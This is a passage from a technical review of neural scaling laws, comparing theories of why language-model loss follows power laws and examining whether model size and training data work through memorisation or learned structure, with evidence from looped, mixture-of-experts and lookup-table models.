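With 80% of the training answers wrong, the networks at first seemed not to have learned the rule. Liu and Lu looked for it in the networks' parameters. Networks trained on correct answers solve this task using regular waves. As the input number goes from 0 to 112, the weights connected to each hidden unit rise and fall at a particular frequency, and the waves combine to give the sum. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit of the networks trained on mostly wrong answers. The filtered networks solved nearly all the test problems. The removed frequencies had mainly stored the wrong answers.

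The rule was still detectable in the training data because the wrong answers were random. A correct answer was about 28 times as common as an error of any particular size.

Liu and Lu also tried a simple version of the filter on a transformer:

| Accuracy | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems with correct answers | 100% | 98.1% |
| Training problems with wrong answers (share memorised) | 100% | 36.8% |
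| New problems | 76.8% | 87.8% |

This filter relies on knowing what form the rule takes. When Liu and Lu selected whole units by strength, without using that knowledge, test accuracy improved much less. They concluded that the rule was spread across many units and mixed with the memorised answers. Natural language has no known equivalent of these waves, so researchers cannot yet use this method to check whether a language model that repeats a memorised error has also learned the correct rule.

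## Why loss follows a power law, and whether that shows storage or learned structure

A learner that only stores examples can produce a power law, as can one that learns general rules, so the power law alone is not enough to establish that larger models generalise. Evidence from scaling curves would be useful because researchers cannot yet read most of a language model's rules from its parameters.

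### A power law from storage alone

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner that keeps a table of every item it has seen, along with the item's label. When an item comes up again, the learner looks up the label. When an item is new, the learner fails. Its expected error after n examples is therefore the probability that the next item is new:

E(n) = Σ θᵢ (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

Here θᵢ is the probability of item i, and (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ is the probability that the item has not come up in n draws.

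Suppose the items follow Zipf's law, as the words in a text roughly do. In the law's general form, the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1 / i^(1+a). When a is larger, rare items make up a smaller share of the data.

After n examples, the learner has probably seen most items with a frequency above 1/n and few of the rarer ones. The boundary between them lies at a rank k proportional to n^(1/(1+a)). All the items beyond rank k have a combined frequency proportional to k^(−a), so

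E(n) ∝ n^(−a/(1+a))

With a = 1, a hundred times as much data cuts the error by 90%. With a = 0.1, the same increase cuts it by only about a third. The exponent in the second case is 0.091, close to the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for dataset size.

This learner never gets a new item right, yet its test error falls as a power law because fewer test items are new to it as the training data grows. A power law alone therefore cannot show that a language model generalises.

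The shape of the curve depends heavily on the data. With a fixed number of equally common items, the same learner's error falls exponentially, and if their frequencies instead fall exponentially with rank, the error falls roughly as 1/n. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) argues more broadly that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and only secondarily on who or what is learning.

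Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning. A language model could not work as a table of whole contexts, because most long passages in a test text never appeared word for word in training. The stored items would have to be smaller, such as facts or short phrases. Hutter also points out that nearly the same calculation applies to a learner that sorts inputs into fixed groups and gives one answer for each group. That learner generalises, since it can label an input it has never seen.

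A model that learns rules can have the same exponent. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) uses artificial data built from production rules, which replace one symbol with a string of others. The rules' frequencies follow Zipf's law, and the model learns a rule once the data contain enough examples of it. The classification error again falls with an exponent of a/(1+a), even though each rule applies to examples the model has not seen.

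### Skills learned in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) extend this reasoning to model size. They propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, each either learned or not. A quantum could be a single fact or a procedure such as addition. Models learn the most frequently used quanta first, and the frequencies follow Zipf's law.

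If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a model can learn is proportional to its parameter count, N. The loss from the quanta it has not learned then falls as N^(−a). If every quantum also requires a fixed number of training examples, the loss falls with dataset size, D, as D^(−a/(1+a)), as it does for Hutter's table.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 artificial tasks. In each task, a network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 random bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Task frequencies followed Zipf's law with a = 0.4. The loss on a single task typically stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, but the average over all tasks fell smoothly, roughly as predicted.

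A 100-bit string has about 10³⁰ possible values, so the test strings were almost certainly new to the networks. To solve a task, a network had to learn which bits mattered and how to combine them. Hutter's table has the same predicted data exponent as these networks, although it only recalls and they apply rules.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured a size exponent of 0.083 on six Pythia models, leaving out a seventh that did not fit the trend. This implies that the frequencies of quanta should fall with rank as a power law with exponent 1.083. To estimate the real frequencies, they grouped 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well, putting two tokens together if training on them would change the model's parameters in similar ways. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell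 with an exponent of about 1.24, which matches the prediction only loosely because the method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

Loss on most tokens fell gradually over several model sizes instead of in one drop. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting such a token draws on many quanta, but they acknowledge that learning might be continuous. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units.

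The quanta model's predicted relation between the exponents also fits poorly. Kaplan's size exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, less than the 0.095 he and his colleagues measured. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, a size exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.258, compared with a fitted 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another. This model predicts equal exponents for size and training steps, which is closer to published results. But both models predict a size exponent of zero if frequencies are proportional to 1/rank, as they roughly are for words. Since measured size exponents are above zero, the frequencies of quanta cannot simply match those of words.

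### Finer resolution of a smooth pattern

Other theories explain the power law without assuming that a network learns a list of separate items. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) suppose that a network represents its inputs as points on a d-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, and that the right prediction varies smoothly across it. A larger network can divide the surface into smaller cells and fit a simple function in each.

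With N cells, the width of a cell is proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a linear function in each cell, its predictions are off by an amount proportional to the width squared. The reducible loss grows as the square of that error, so it is proportional to the fourth power of the width:

reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many parameters, which would explain why loss falls slowly and keeps falling over such a wide range of model sizes.

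The prediction worked well for small networks trained to imitate other networks, where Sharma and Kaplan could control d. For GPT-type language models, an exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90. The theory allows for this because 4/d is, strictly speaking, a lower limit on the exponent, and a function with a simple structure can be easier to learn. But a lower limit is much harder to refute than an exact value, so the language result supports the theory only weakly.

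Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) applied the same argument to data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. As the training set grows, the distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks in proportion to D^(−1/d), so a large network that fits every training example exactly makes better predictions between them. In this account, storage and generalisation are the same process, because the model retains the answer at every training point and relies on smoothness to predict the points in between.

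Bahri and colleagues call this behaviour resolution-limited. They contrast it with variance-limited behaviour, in which the loss approaches its limit with an exponent of 1 because random variation averages out. Kaplan and colleagues relied on this averaging when they chose the data term in their joint formula. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) explains that both behaviours occur in the same model. The exponent depends on the data for the resource that limits performance, and is 1 for a resource that is already plentiful. The exponents in language-model scaling laws are much smaller than 1, which suggests that model size and data limited performance in those experiments.

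In image experiments, Bahri and colleagues found that the exponent changed considerably when they switched datasets or added noise to the images, but not when they merged the labels into broader classes. The link between the exponent and the measured dimension was less clear for real images than for artificial data.

### Features that share dimensions

The quanta model gives each unit its own parameters. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies what happens when units have to share them. A model of width m represents each feature of its input, such as a word or concept, as a direction in m-dimensional space. Only m directions can be fully independent, so a model can represent more than m features only if their directions overlap. This overlap is called superposition, and it causes each active feature to slightly disturb the others.

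The researchers trained a small network to pass up to 10,240 features through a narrow layer and then recover them. They controlled how much the features overlapped by adjusting weight decay. With little overlap, the network represented only the most common features, and the loss was proportional to the total frequency of the rest. That total falls as m^(−a) under Zipf's law, as in the quanta model.

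With strong overlap, the network represented every feature, and the loss came from interference. When many directions share m dimensions as evenly as possible, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. The loss therefore fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, including some that were not power laws. The frequencies affected the exponent only when a was above about 0.5, raising it to about 2a.

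To compare this with real models, Liu and colleagues treated each vocabulary token as a feature and examined the output layers of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04). The Chinchilla results imply a similar exponent of −0.88.

The transformer layers, which process these representations, also contribute loss that depends on model size. Liu and colleagues did not model this loss, but they argue that it probably falls at a similar rate, because developers choose widths and depths that roughly balance the two sources of loss. The agreement is therefore encouraging but does not isolate interference as the cause.

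Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* extends the theory to depth and training time. Its formula adds three terms, which are proportional to 1/width, 1/depth and the inverse cube root of training time. If width and depth grow together, the first two terms fall as N^(−1/3), where N is the parameter count, which is close to the Chinchilla exponents. Fitting the formula to about 200 Chinchilla runs gives exponents of 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data.

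He attributes the cube root to softmax, the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. When the right probabilities are concentrated on a few options, the scores must keep growing while the training signal weakens. This happens whether or not the data contain power laws. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) found this growth in some of the attention heads of language models, which also use softmax, but not in the output layer. The exponent near one third may therefore be right even though the mechanism operates in a different part of the model than first proposed.

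Liu concludes that these exponents come from the architecture and broad properties of the data, not from Zipf's law. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) instead says that fitted exponents depend more on the data distribution than on architectural details, a pattern that current theory only partly explains. It also notes that rigorous theory of scaling laws does not yet cover transformers or attention.

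### Longer usable context

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from measurements of text, without fitting it to the scaling curve. They start from the idea that more training text lets a model use words further back.

Nearby tokens are strongly correlated, and the correlation weakens with distance. Cagnetta and colleagues measure its strength at a distance of n tokens by comparing how often each pair of tokens occurs that far apart with how often it would by chance. They find that the strength falls approximately as n^(−β).

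In a dataset of D tokens, random variation in these counts is proportional to 1/√D. A model can detect a correlation only if it is stronger than this noise. Setting n^(−β) equal to D^(−1/2) gives the longest usable context:

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

A longer context also makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that remains, even for an ideal predictor, falls towards its floor as n^(−γ). If a model quickly learns to make good use of all the context within its reach, its reducible loss is determined by the length of that context:

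reducible loss ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The researchers tested this formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103. They estimated β from token counts and γ from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. They then fitted exponents to the learning curves of GPT-2-style models and compared these exponents with the formula's predictions.

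| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| γ (fall in uncertainty with context) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (fall in correlation with distance) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed data exponent (95% interval) | Overlaps the prediction in fits to up to 10 of the first 12 points | Overlaps the prediction in fits to all 8 points |

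On TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much text. Doubling the text lowers the predicted reducible loss by about 12% on TinyStories, compared with 9% on WikiText.

A stricter test is to examine each context length separately. According to the theory, the learning curves for different lengths all have the same shape, apart from a shift and a change of scale that depend only on β and γ. After this adjustment, the measured curves fell approximately on a single curve.

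Even with the largest datasets, the test's usable context was only a few tens of tokens, while current models can accept more than 100,000. On WikiText, correlations weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the researchers used only the shorter distances to estimate β. They also fitted γ without subtracting a floor from the losses. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can reduce a fitted exponent by more than half. The values for the two datasets are therefore hard to compare with the Chinchilla exponents.

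This theory gives stronger grounds than the others for thinking that models learn structure. A table of exact contexts would be of little use at 30 tokens, because few sequences of that length recur. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore expect models that count word sequences to learn too slowly to use the available context. The transformers learned quickly. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, their loss approached its floor faster than the overall loss fell, so they must have treated different contexts as similar. They could still have memorised individual passages.

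### From Zipf's law to Hilberg's hypothesis

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) also starts from the statistics of language, but derives the scaling law through a chain of theorems.

If word frequencies are proportional to 1 / rank^(1+a), the number of distinct words in a text of t words is proportional to t^b, where b = 1/(1+a). This relationship, called Heaps' law, means that new words keep appearing, but at a decreasing rate. Suppose each new word brings some information that a reader could not have predicted but can recognise the next time. The total information in the text then has two parts, one that grows in proportion to the text's length and one that grows as t^b. Hilberg's hypothesis is that natural language has this second part.

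The second part adds an average amount per token proportional to t^(b−1) over t tokens. The reducible loss of a model that has learned from t tokens should therefore fall with an exponent of 1 − b. This equals a/(1+a), the exponent of Hutter's table.

Estimates from a compression program put b near 0.8 for a range of languages. With this value, the formulas of Michaud and colleagues give exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for model size. Dębowski notes that both are well above Kaplan's 0.095 and 0.076. They are also below the corrected Chinchilla exponents, which come from a formula that includes a floor on the loss. The theory correctly predicts a power law, but it predicts the exponents only roughly.

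Dębowski illustrates the chain with an artificial source called the Santa Fe process. Each token consists of a number k and a bit. The numbers follow Zipf's law, and an independent coin toss fixes the bit for each k, so it is the same every time that k appears. A text from this source might contain "item 7 is 1, item 2 is 0, item 7 is 1". Dębowski calls the sequence of bits "knowledge" and the sequence of numbers "narration".

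The process satisfies all four laws in the chain, although no bit helps predict another. A model can improve only by learning how often each number occurs or by storing the bits. Even if Hilberg's hypothesis is true of natural language, that would not show that the extra information has any structure beyond a long list of facts.

### Power laws and word pairs

*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a bigram model, which predicts the next word from the current one alone. An unrestricted bigram model can store a separate list of next-word probabilities for every word. Enoch and Dohmatob instead represent each word by m fixed random numbers and train only the layer that turns these numbers into predictions. They then calculate how much less accurate this model is than the unrestricted one, measured by squared error.

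If word frequencies fall faster than 1/rank, the extra error falls as m^(−a). Here all the words share the same dimensions, but a model that stored the m most common words perfectly and ignored the rest would have the same exponent. So we can't tell from the exponent whether a model shares its representations. Liu and colleagues obtained 1/m from sharing because their network was nonlinear and could limit the interference between rare features.

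If word frequencies are exactly proportional to 1/rank, the extra error from limited width is proportional to log(d/m) / log d, where d is the vocabulary size and m is the width. With 50,000 words, increasing the width from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers this error by 18%, and increasing it again to 4,000 lowers it by 22%. A power law would give the same percentage each time. The frequencies in WikiText-2 and OpenWebText fall slightly more slowly than 1/rank, with exponents of 0.935 and 0.944. For exponents like these, the theory predicts little improvement until the width is a substantial fraction of the vocabulary. Experiments on both datasets matched the formulas closely. In this simple model, single-word frequencies therefore do not produce a power law in width, so they are not enough to explain real scaling laws.

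Barkeshli and colleagues removed Zipf's law from the training data. They generated a random network of 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links, in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of a link and each node had about 13 neighbours on average. Each training sequence was a random walk from node to node along the links. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law.

Two-layer transformers trained to predict the next node still followed scaling laws, with average exponents of 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters. Power laws fitted the curves better than exponentials did, with about 24 times less squared error for data and about 7 times less for parameters. The loss can therefore follow a power law even when the data contains none.

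This experiment does not show that the transformers learned anything more general than a table. Barkeshli and colleagues describe the task as essentially learning a table of probabilities. Because the links are random, a model cannot work out one from the others and has to store them all, which takes about 570,000 bits. Counting how often each node follows another would lower the reducible loss in proportion to 1/D, faster than the transformers did. Yet most test walks are sequences the models never saw, so good predictions on new sequences can come entirely from stored parts.

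The researchers also trained transformers on text generated by progressively simpler language models, ending with a bigram model. The exponent for parameters changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. This supports the view that the data affect at least some exponents, even if loss can follow a power law without power laws in the data.

### Telling the theories apart

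| Theory | What the model stores | What different inputs share |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | One answer for each item | Nothing |
| Quanta | A separate unit for each fact or skill | Every input that needs a unit uses the same one |
| Data manifold | Predictions for small regions | Nearby inputs get similar predictions |
| Superposition | A direction for each feature | All features use the same dimensions |
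| Usable context | Correlations between tokens, up to a certain distance | The same correlations apply throughout the text |
| Random-features bigram | The link from word representations to next words | All words use the same dimensions |

Some of these theories are compatible. Superposition describes how a model represents features, which could be facts or parts of rules, and the usable-context theory does not specify how the parameters represent what the model has learned.

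Experiments with artificial text could test some of the differences between these theories. If researchers raised only a, which sets the frequencies of facts, from 0.1 to 0.4, the quanta model predicts that the exponent for model size would rise fourfold. With strong superposition, the exponent for width would stay near 1. Researchers could also shuffle the sentences within each document, which would weaken long-range correlations without changing word frequencies. The usable-context theory predicts that shuffling would change the data exponent, but a theory based only on word frequencies does not.

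Neither experiment would separate storage from learned structure, because facts and rules can have the same frequencies and produce the same exponents. To separate them, researchers would need to measure how the loss on test items absent from the training set changes as that set grows. If a model only stores answers, its loss on those items stays at the level of guessing, however much other data it is trained on. If it interpolates between examples, the loss falls gradually as the nearest training example gets closer. If it learns a discrete rule, the loss drops abruptly on all the items the rule covers.

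## Does model size set only how much is stored?

Larger models remember more facts and also predict new text better, which makes it tempting to explain the better predictions by the extra storage. Written out, the argument is:

1. The number of bits a model can store grows with its number of parameters.
2. A model's loss on new text falls as its number of parameters grows.
3. Nothing else that matters for prediction changes with size.
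4. Therefore, larger models predict better because they store more.

The first two premises have good support. Allen-Zhu and Li, among others, found that capacity is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and the scaling laws establish the second. People rarely state the third, but the conclusion depends on it, and taken literally it is false. Doubling the parameters of an ordinary transformer also roughly doubles the computation it does for each token, and makes it wider, deeper or both. Larger models also learn faster. Kaplan and colleagues found that they need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, and Nguyen and colleagues found that they memorise even random strings sooner.

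A defender of the argument can weaken the third premise to say that these other changes have little effect on the loss. This version is harder to dismiss, because most current models have far too little capacity to hold their training text, so more capacity should lower the loss. Storage alone can produce a power law, as it does in Hutter's lookup table. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's parameter count affects its loss much more than its shape does.

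The word "store" also needs a narrow meaning. Everything a model learns is in its parameters, so if storage includes every rule and procedure, it is true almost by definition that size sets only how much is stored. A narrower claim worth testing is that larger models do better because they hold more facts, phrases and other particular items. If so, extra computation should not help a model whose parameter count stays the same, and extra parameters should help as much as they do in an ordinary larger model, even if the computation per token stays the same. Researchers can't test these predictions with ordinary transformers, because parameters and computation grow together in them, but some newer designs separate the two.

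### More computation with the same parameters

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it predicts each token. Running three layers four times takes as much computation as running twelve separate layers once, but uses a quarter of the parameters.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) compares looped and ordinary models on two artificial tasks. In the first, models with 1 million to 40 million parameters learned biographies of up to 500,000 invented people, with 1,000 exposures to each. Both kinds of model stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping four times added no capacity.

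The second task was to work out expressions such as (a × b) + c in arithmetic modulo 23 and give the answer directly, without writing any intermediate steps. This requires few facts but many operations in the right order. The table shows accuracy by the number of operations:

| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
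| 3 layers, run four times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 12 separate layers | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

On the longest expressions, the looped model did far better than a model with four times as many layers and the same computation. Looping was not always better than adding separate layers. On expressions with 16 operations, six layers run twice did slightly worse than 12 separate layers. But every looped model beat the unlooped model with the same number of parameters. *CHASE* (2026) found the same effect in Mamba, a design that does not rely on attention. On expressions with 24 operations, a model that ran four layers six times gave the right answer 99% of the time.

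These tasks were chosen to separate facts from calculation, and ordinary text mixes them. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the effect of looping on the loss for educational web pages. They trained 116 models, each running the equivalent of 20 layers, and looped the middle layers 1, 2, 4 or 8 times. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula:

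L = E + A / (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^α + B / D^β

N_once is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, N_rec is the number in the looped layers, and r is the number of loops. If only the parameter count mattered, φ would be 0, because running the same layers again would not lower the loss. If repeating a layer were as good as adding a new one, φ would be 1. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. At four loops, a model with 410 million parameters did as well as an unlooped model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an unlooped model with a billion.

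This gain came without any new parameters, which is strong evidence against the claim that size affects loss only through storage. But with the same training compute, models with four loops had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 nats higher than unlooped ones, which is evidence that separate parameters are also valuable. The value of φ depends on the training method and the design, since one change to the method lowered it to 0.38 and a change to the design raised it to 0.65.

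Results on particular skills are less clear than those on artificial tasks. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Saunshi and colleagues in which looping helped more with reasoning than with memorisation. But Schwethelm and colleagues found that φ was higher for factual questions than for the overall loss, so looping also helped models answer from memory. They found no consistent difference between looped and unlooped models on mathematical word problems, but most of their models were probably too weak at mathematics to show one, because they were small and were trained on few tokens. Looping could improve factual answers without adding capacity if these models had unused capacity and the extra computation helped them learn or retrieve facts.

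### More parameters with the same computation

A mixture-of-experts model does the reverse of looping. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many such networks, called experts, in each layer. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process it. Adding experts therefore increases the total number of parameters but barely changes how many are active, meaning used for a given token.

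In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained dense and mixture-of-experts models to memorise phone books of invented names and numbers. They recorded the largest phone book from which each model could give at least 90% of the numbers exactly. This maximum size depended on the model's total number of parameters, however few were active. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters memorised a larger phone book than a dense model with ten times as many.

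In another experiment, models trained to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points were tested on networks they had not seen. Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model helped little, whereas making a dense model wider steadily raised accuracy. The number of active parameters predicted success better than the total number did.

The same pattern appeared when Jelassi and colleagues trained models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Mixture-of-experts models did about as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters on trivia and other questions of fact, but worse on mathematics and commonsense questions. The training text included the training sets of the tests, which may have made recall more useful.

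At equal loss, the mixture-of-experts models knew more facts than the dense models and reasoned about equally well. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Parameters vs FLOPs* that models with equal loss did equally well on world knowledge whatever their share of active parameters, but those with a smaller share did worse on reading comprehension. In both studies, models with a smaller share of active parameters were relatively better at recalling facts than at working with the text in the prompt, which shows that models can reach the same average loss with different mixtures of abilities.

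Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that extra parameters can even make a model worse at mathematics problems. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, the loss on training and validation text kept falling and accuracy on trivia questions kept rising. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell. It peaked at about 6 billion total parameters, or near 20 training tokens per parameter. The decline remained after further training on mathematics problems with rewards for correct answers, and also when they took the most common of 128 answers.

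Nakamura and colleagues suggest that this decline occurred because each expert received too few training tokens to learn procedures well, although it could still store facts. More data might therefore move the peak to larger models, in line with the interaction between size and data in the scaling laws. A shortage of computation can't fully explain the decline, because the computation per token stayed the same as the number of experts grew. Still, at the same number of tokens per parameter, models that used more experts, and therefore more computation, for each token were better at mathematics.

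The labels on these tests should be treated with some caution. Nakamura and colleagues classify HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage, as a test of memorisation, while Jelassi and colleagues classify it as a test of commonsense reasoning. The phone-book and shortest-path tasks are better evidence because the experimenters knew which task could be solved by recall alone.

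### A lookup table for short phrases

Experts both store and process information. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), from Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek, gave a model a component called Engram that does little except store information. Engram is a large table of learned lists of numbers.

At each position in the text, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capitalisation. Fixed formulas turn each group into row numbers in the table. A formula can give different phrases the same row, so Engram uses eight formulas for each group and combines the rows they point to. The model then compares the result with its current representation of the context to set a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the result by that number, which can suppress an irrelevant entry. A larger table adds parameters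 without adding computation, because the model still reads only a few rows per token.

To test the table, Cheng and colleagues started from a mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active. For a second model, they removed 17 of the 72 experts that the router could choose from in each layer and used the freed parameters for a table of 5.7 billion parameters. Both models had the same total size, used the same amount of computation and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

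| Test | Experts only | Experts and table | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about people, places and works) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |

The largest gains were on reasoning rather than on PopQA and TriviaQA, which suggests that storage helps with more than recall. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the work that the table saves. An ordinary model takes about six layers to get from "Wales" as a country to "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person. A table can supply this almost at once, leaving the later layers free for other work. As evidence, they found that the internal representations at layer 5 of the model with the table most resembled those at about layer 12 of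 the other model. This evidence is indirect, since similar representations don't prove that the freed layers caused the gains in reasoning.

The table could not replace the experts altogether. In smaller models, the loss was lowest when the table took 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters. When it took about 60%, the models did no better than those without a table, and beyond that they did worse. All these models had the same total storage space, so the amount of space alone did not determine the loss.

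Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives the storage argument its best support. They kept the design of a 3-billion-parameter model fixed and attached larger and larger tables, adding as many as 13 billion parameters. The loss fell as a power law in the number of table entries, although the computation per token did not grow. Extra storage can therefore produce a scaling law in a trained language model, as it does in Hutter's theory.

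Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table in the finished 26.7-billion-parameter model. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept 29% to 44% of its original score. On reading comprehension, where the prompt contains the passage needed, it kept 81% to 93%. Removing the table hurt recall much more than the use of information in the prompt. The test probably overstates the model's dependence on the table, because the other layers had trained with it and could not adjust to its removal. They drew no conclusions about reasoning from this test, because the sudden change made scores on more complex tasks too noisy.

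### The best size for facts and for code

Developers of ordinary dense models can't choose storage and computation separately, but they can choose between a larger model and more training text. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* whether the best choice depends on the skill. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and measured the loss on correct answers in 19 sets of factual questions and programming tasks.

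For a given compute budget, larger models trained on less text did best on factual questions, while smaller models trained on more text did best on code. Part of the difference came from the training data, which was about 58% knowledge-rich documents and 20% code. When Roberts and colleagues raised the share of either kind, the best model size for that skill rose too. But with equal shares of relevant data, the best size was still larger for factual questions than for code. The two sizes matched only when the training data contained about 2.1 times as much code as knowledge-rich text. The researchers tested these mixtures only at the smallest budget.

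They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. A model can use a few rules of Python in many programs, but knowing one person's birthplace rarely helps it work out another's. However, their results don't show a clean split between the two. Coding tests that covered many programming languages favoured larger models than tests of Python alone did, perhaps because rare languages require more separate details. Code is also only a stand-in for reasoning in this study.

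The best size also depended on the text used to measure the loss. The best sizes for a validation set of code and one of web pages differed by more than 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at the three largest. A single "optimal" size therefore reflects a particular balance of skills. The comparison supports the view that facts need more parameters, but it cannot show that storage is the only reason larger models help, because the larger models also did more computation per token.

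### Different kinds of size

Some researchers have proposed splitting model size into parameters and computation. *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025) describes models that run several streams of computation in parallel with the same parameters. It compares models trained on code with models trained on The Pile, and conjectures that parameters mainly affect memorisation and computation mainly affects reasoning. The results for phone books and looped models, and the mathematics scores of mixture-of-experts models, all fit this tendency. But it does not always hold, since looping also improved answers to factual questions and Engram's table improved reasoning.

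"Computation" also covers width and depth, which do different things. Width limits how much information a model can pass from one step to the next. Jelassi and colleagues proved this for the problem of deciding whether two points in a graph share a neighbour, which requires comparing their lists of links. In a one-layer transformer, attention has to fit everything relevant into a list of numbers whose length depends on the model's width, and the experts receive only that list. Below a certain width, no number of experts can solve the problem. A dense model with the same total number of parameters may succeed because it is wider, for example about eight times as wide as a model with 64 experts.

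They proved the opposite for memorising arbitrary labels. In either design, the total number of parameters has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of labels, but a mixture-of-experts model can memorise them with far fewer parameters active at once. These proofs cover only a single layer, and a deeper model could combine the information in stages.

Depth sets how many steps a model can take in sequence. Basareh and colleagues cite experiments by Chen and Zou (2024) in which one attention layer was enough for memorisation, but reasoning and generalisation took two or three. In their own experiments, the number of facts a model of fixed width could memorise grew more slowly than its number of layers. Depth therefore gave no special advantage for storage, but it can make new calculations possible. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* proves a related result for a simplified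 looped transformer that decides whether a chain of links connects two points. Each loop can join the chains found so far end to end, so about one more loop is enough to double the length of the longest chain.

This seems to conflict with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that shape matters little. But they measured average loss, which would barely change even if loss changed a lot on the few tokens that need many steps. Even the 3% gap between their 6-layer and 48-layer models is not negligible, since by their law for model size, removing a third of a model's parameters would raise loss by as much.

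A language model's total number of parameters approximately determines how many facts it can store. The number of active parameters is a poor guide to how many facts a mixture-of-experts model can store. Even in dense models, size affects more than storage, because width, depth and computation grow with storage capacity. The 2020 scaling law for model size combines the gains from all four.

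## Does the training data set what a model can produce?

The other half of the common interpretation is that the distribution of the training data determines what a model produces. *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023), a post by an OpenAI researcher, states the strongest form of this claim. After almost a year of training generative models there, the researcher concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". In the researcher's experience, models of quite different designs seemed to end up alike after enough training on the same data, and different kinds of image generator even produced the same images. The post contains no measurements, and it limits the claim to models with enough parameters and training time.

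A more moderate version of the claim is that a pretrained model is a compressed approximation of the distribution its training text came from. The model learns common patterns first and rarer ones later. The data determine what it can learn, and its size and training time determine how much of that it does learn. On this view, a model can keep getting better at predicting web pages while improving only slowly at research mathematics, which is very rare on the web.

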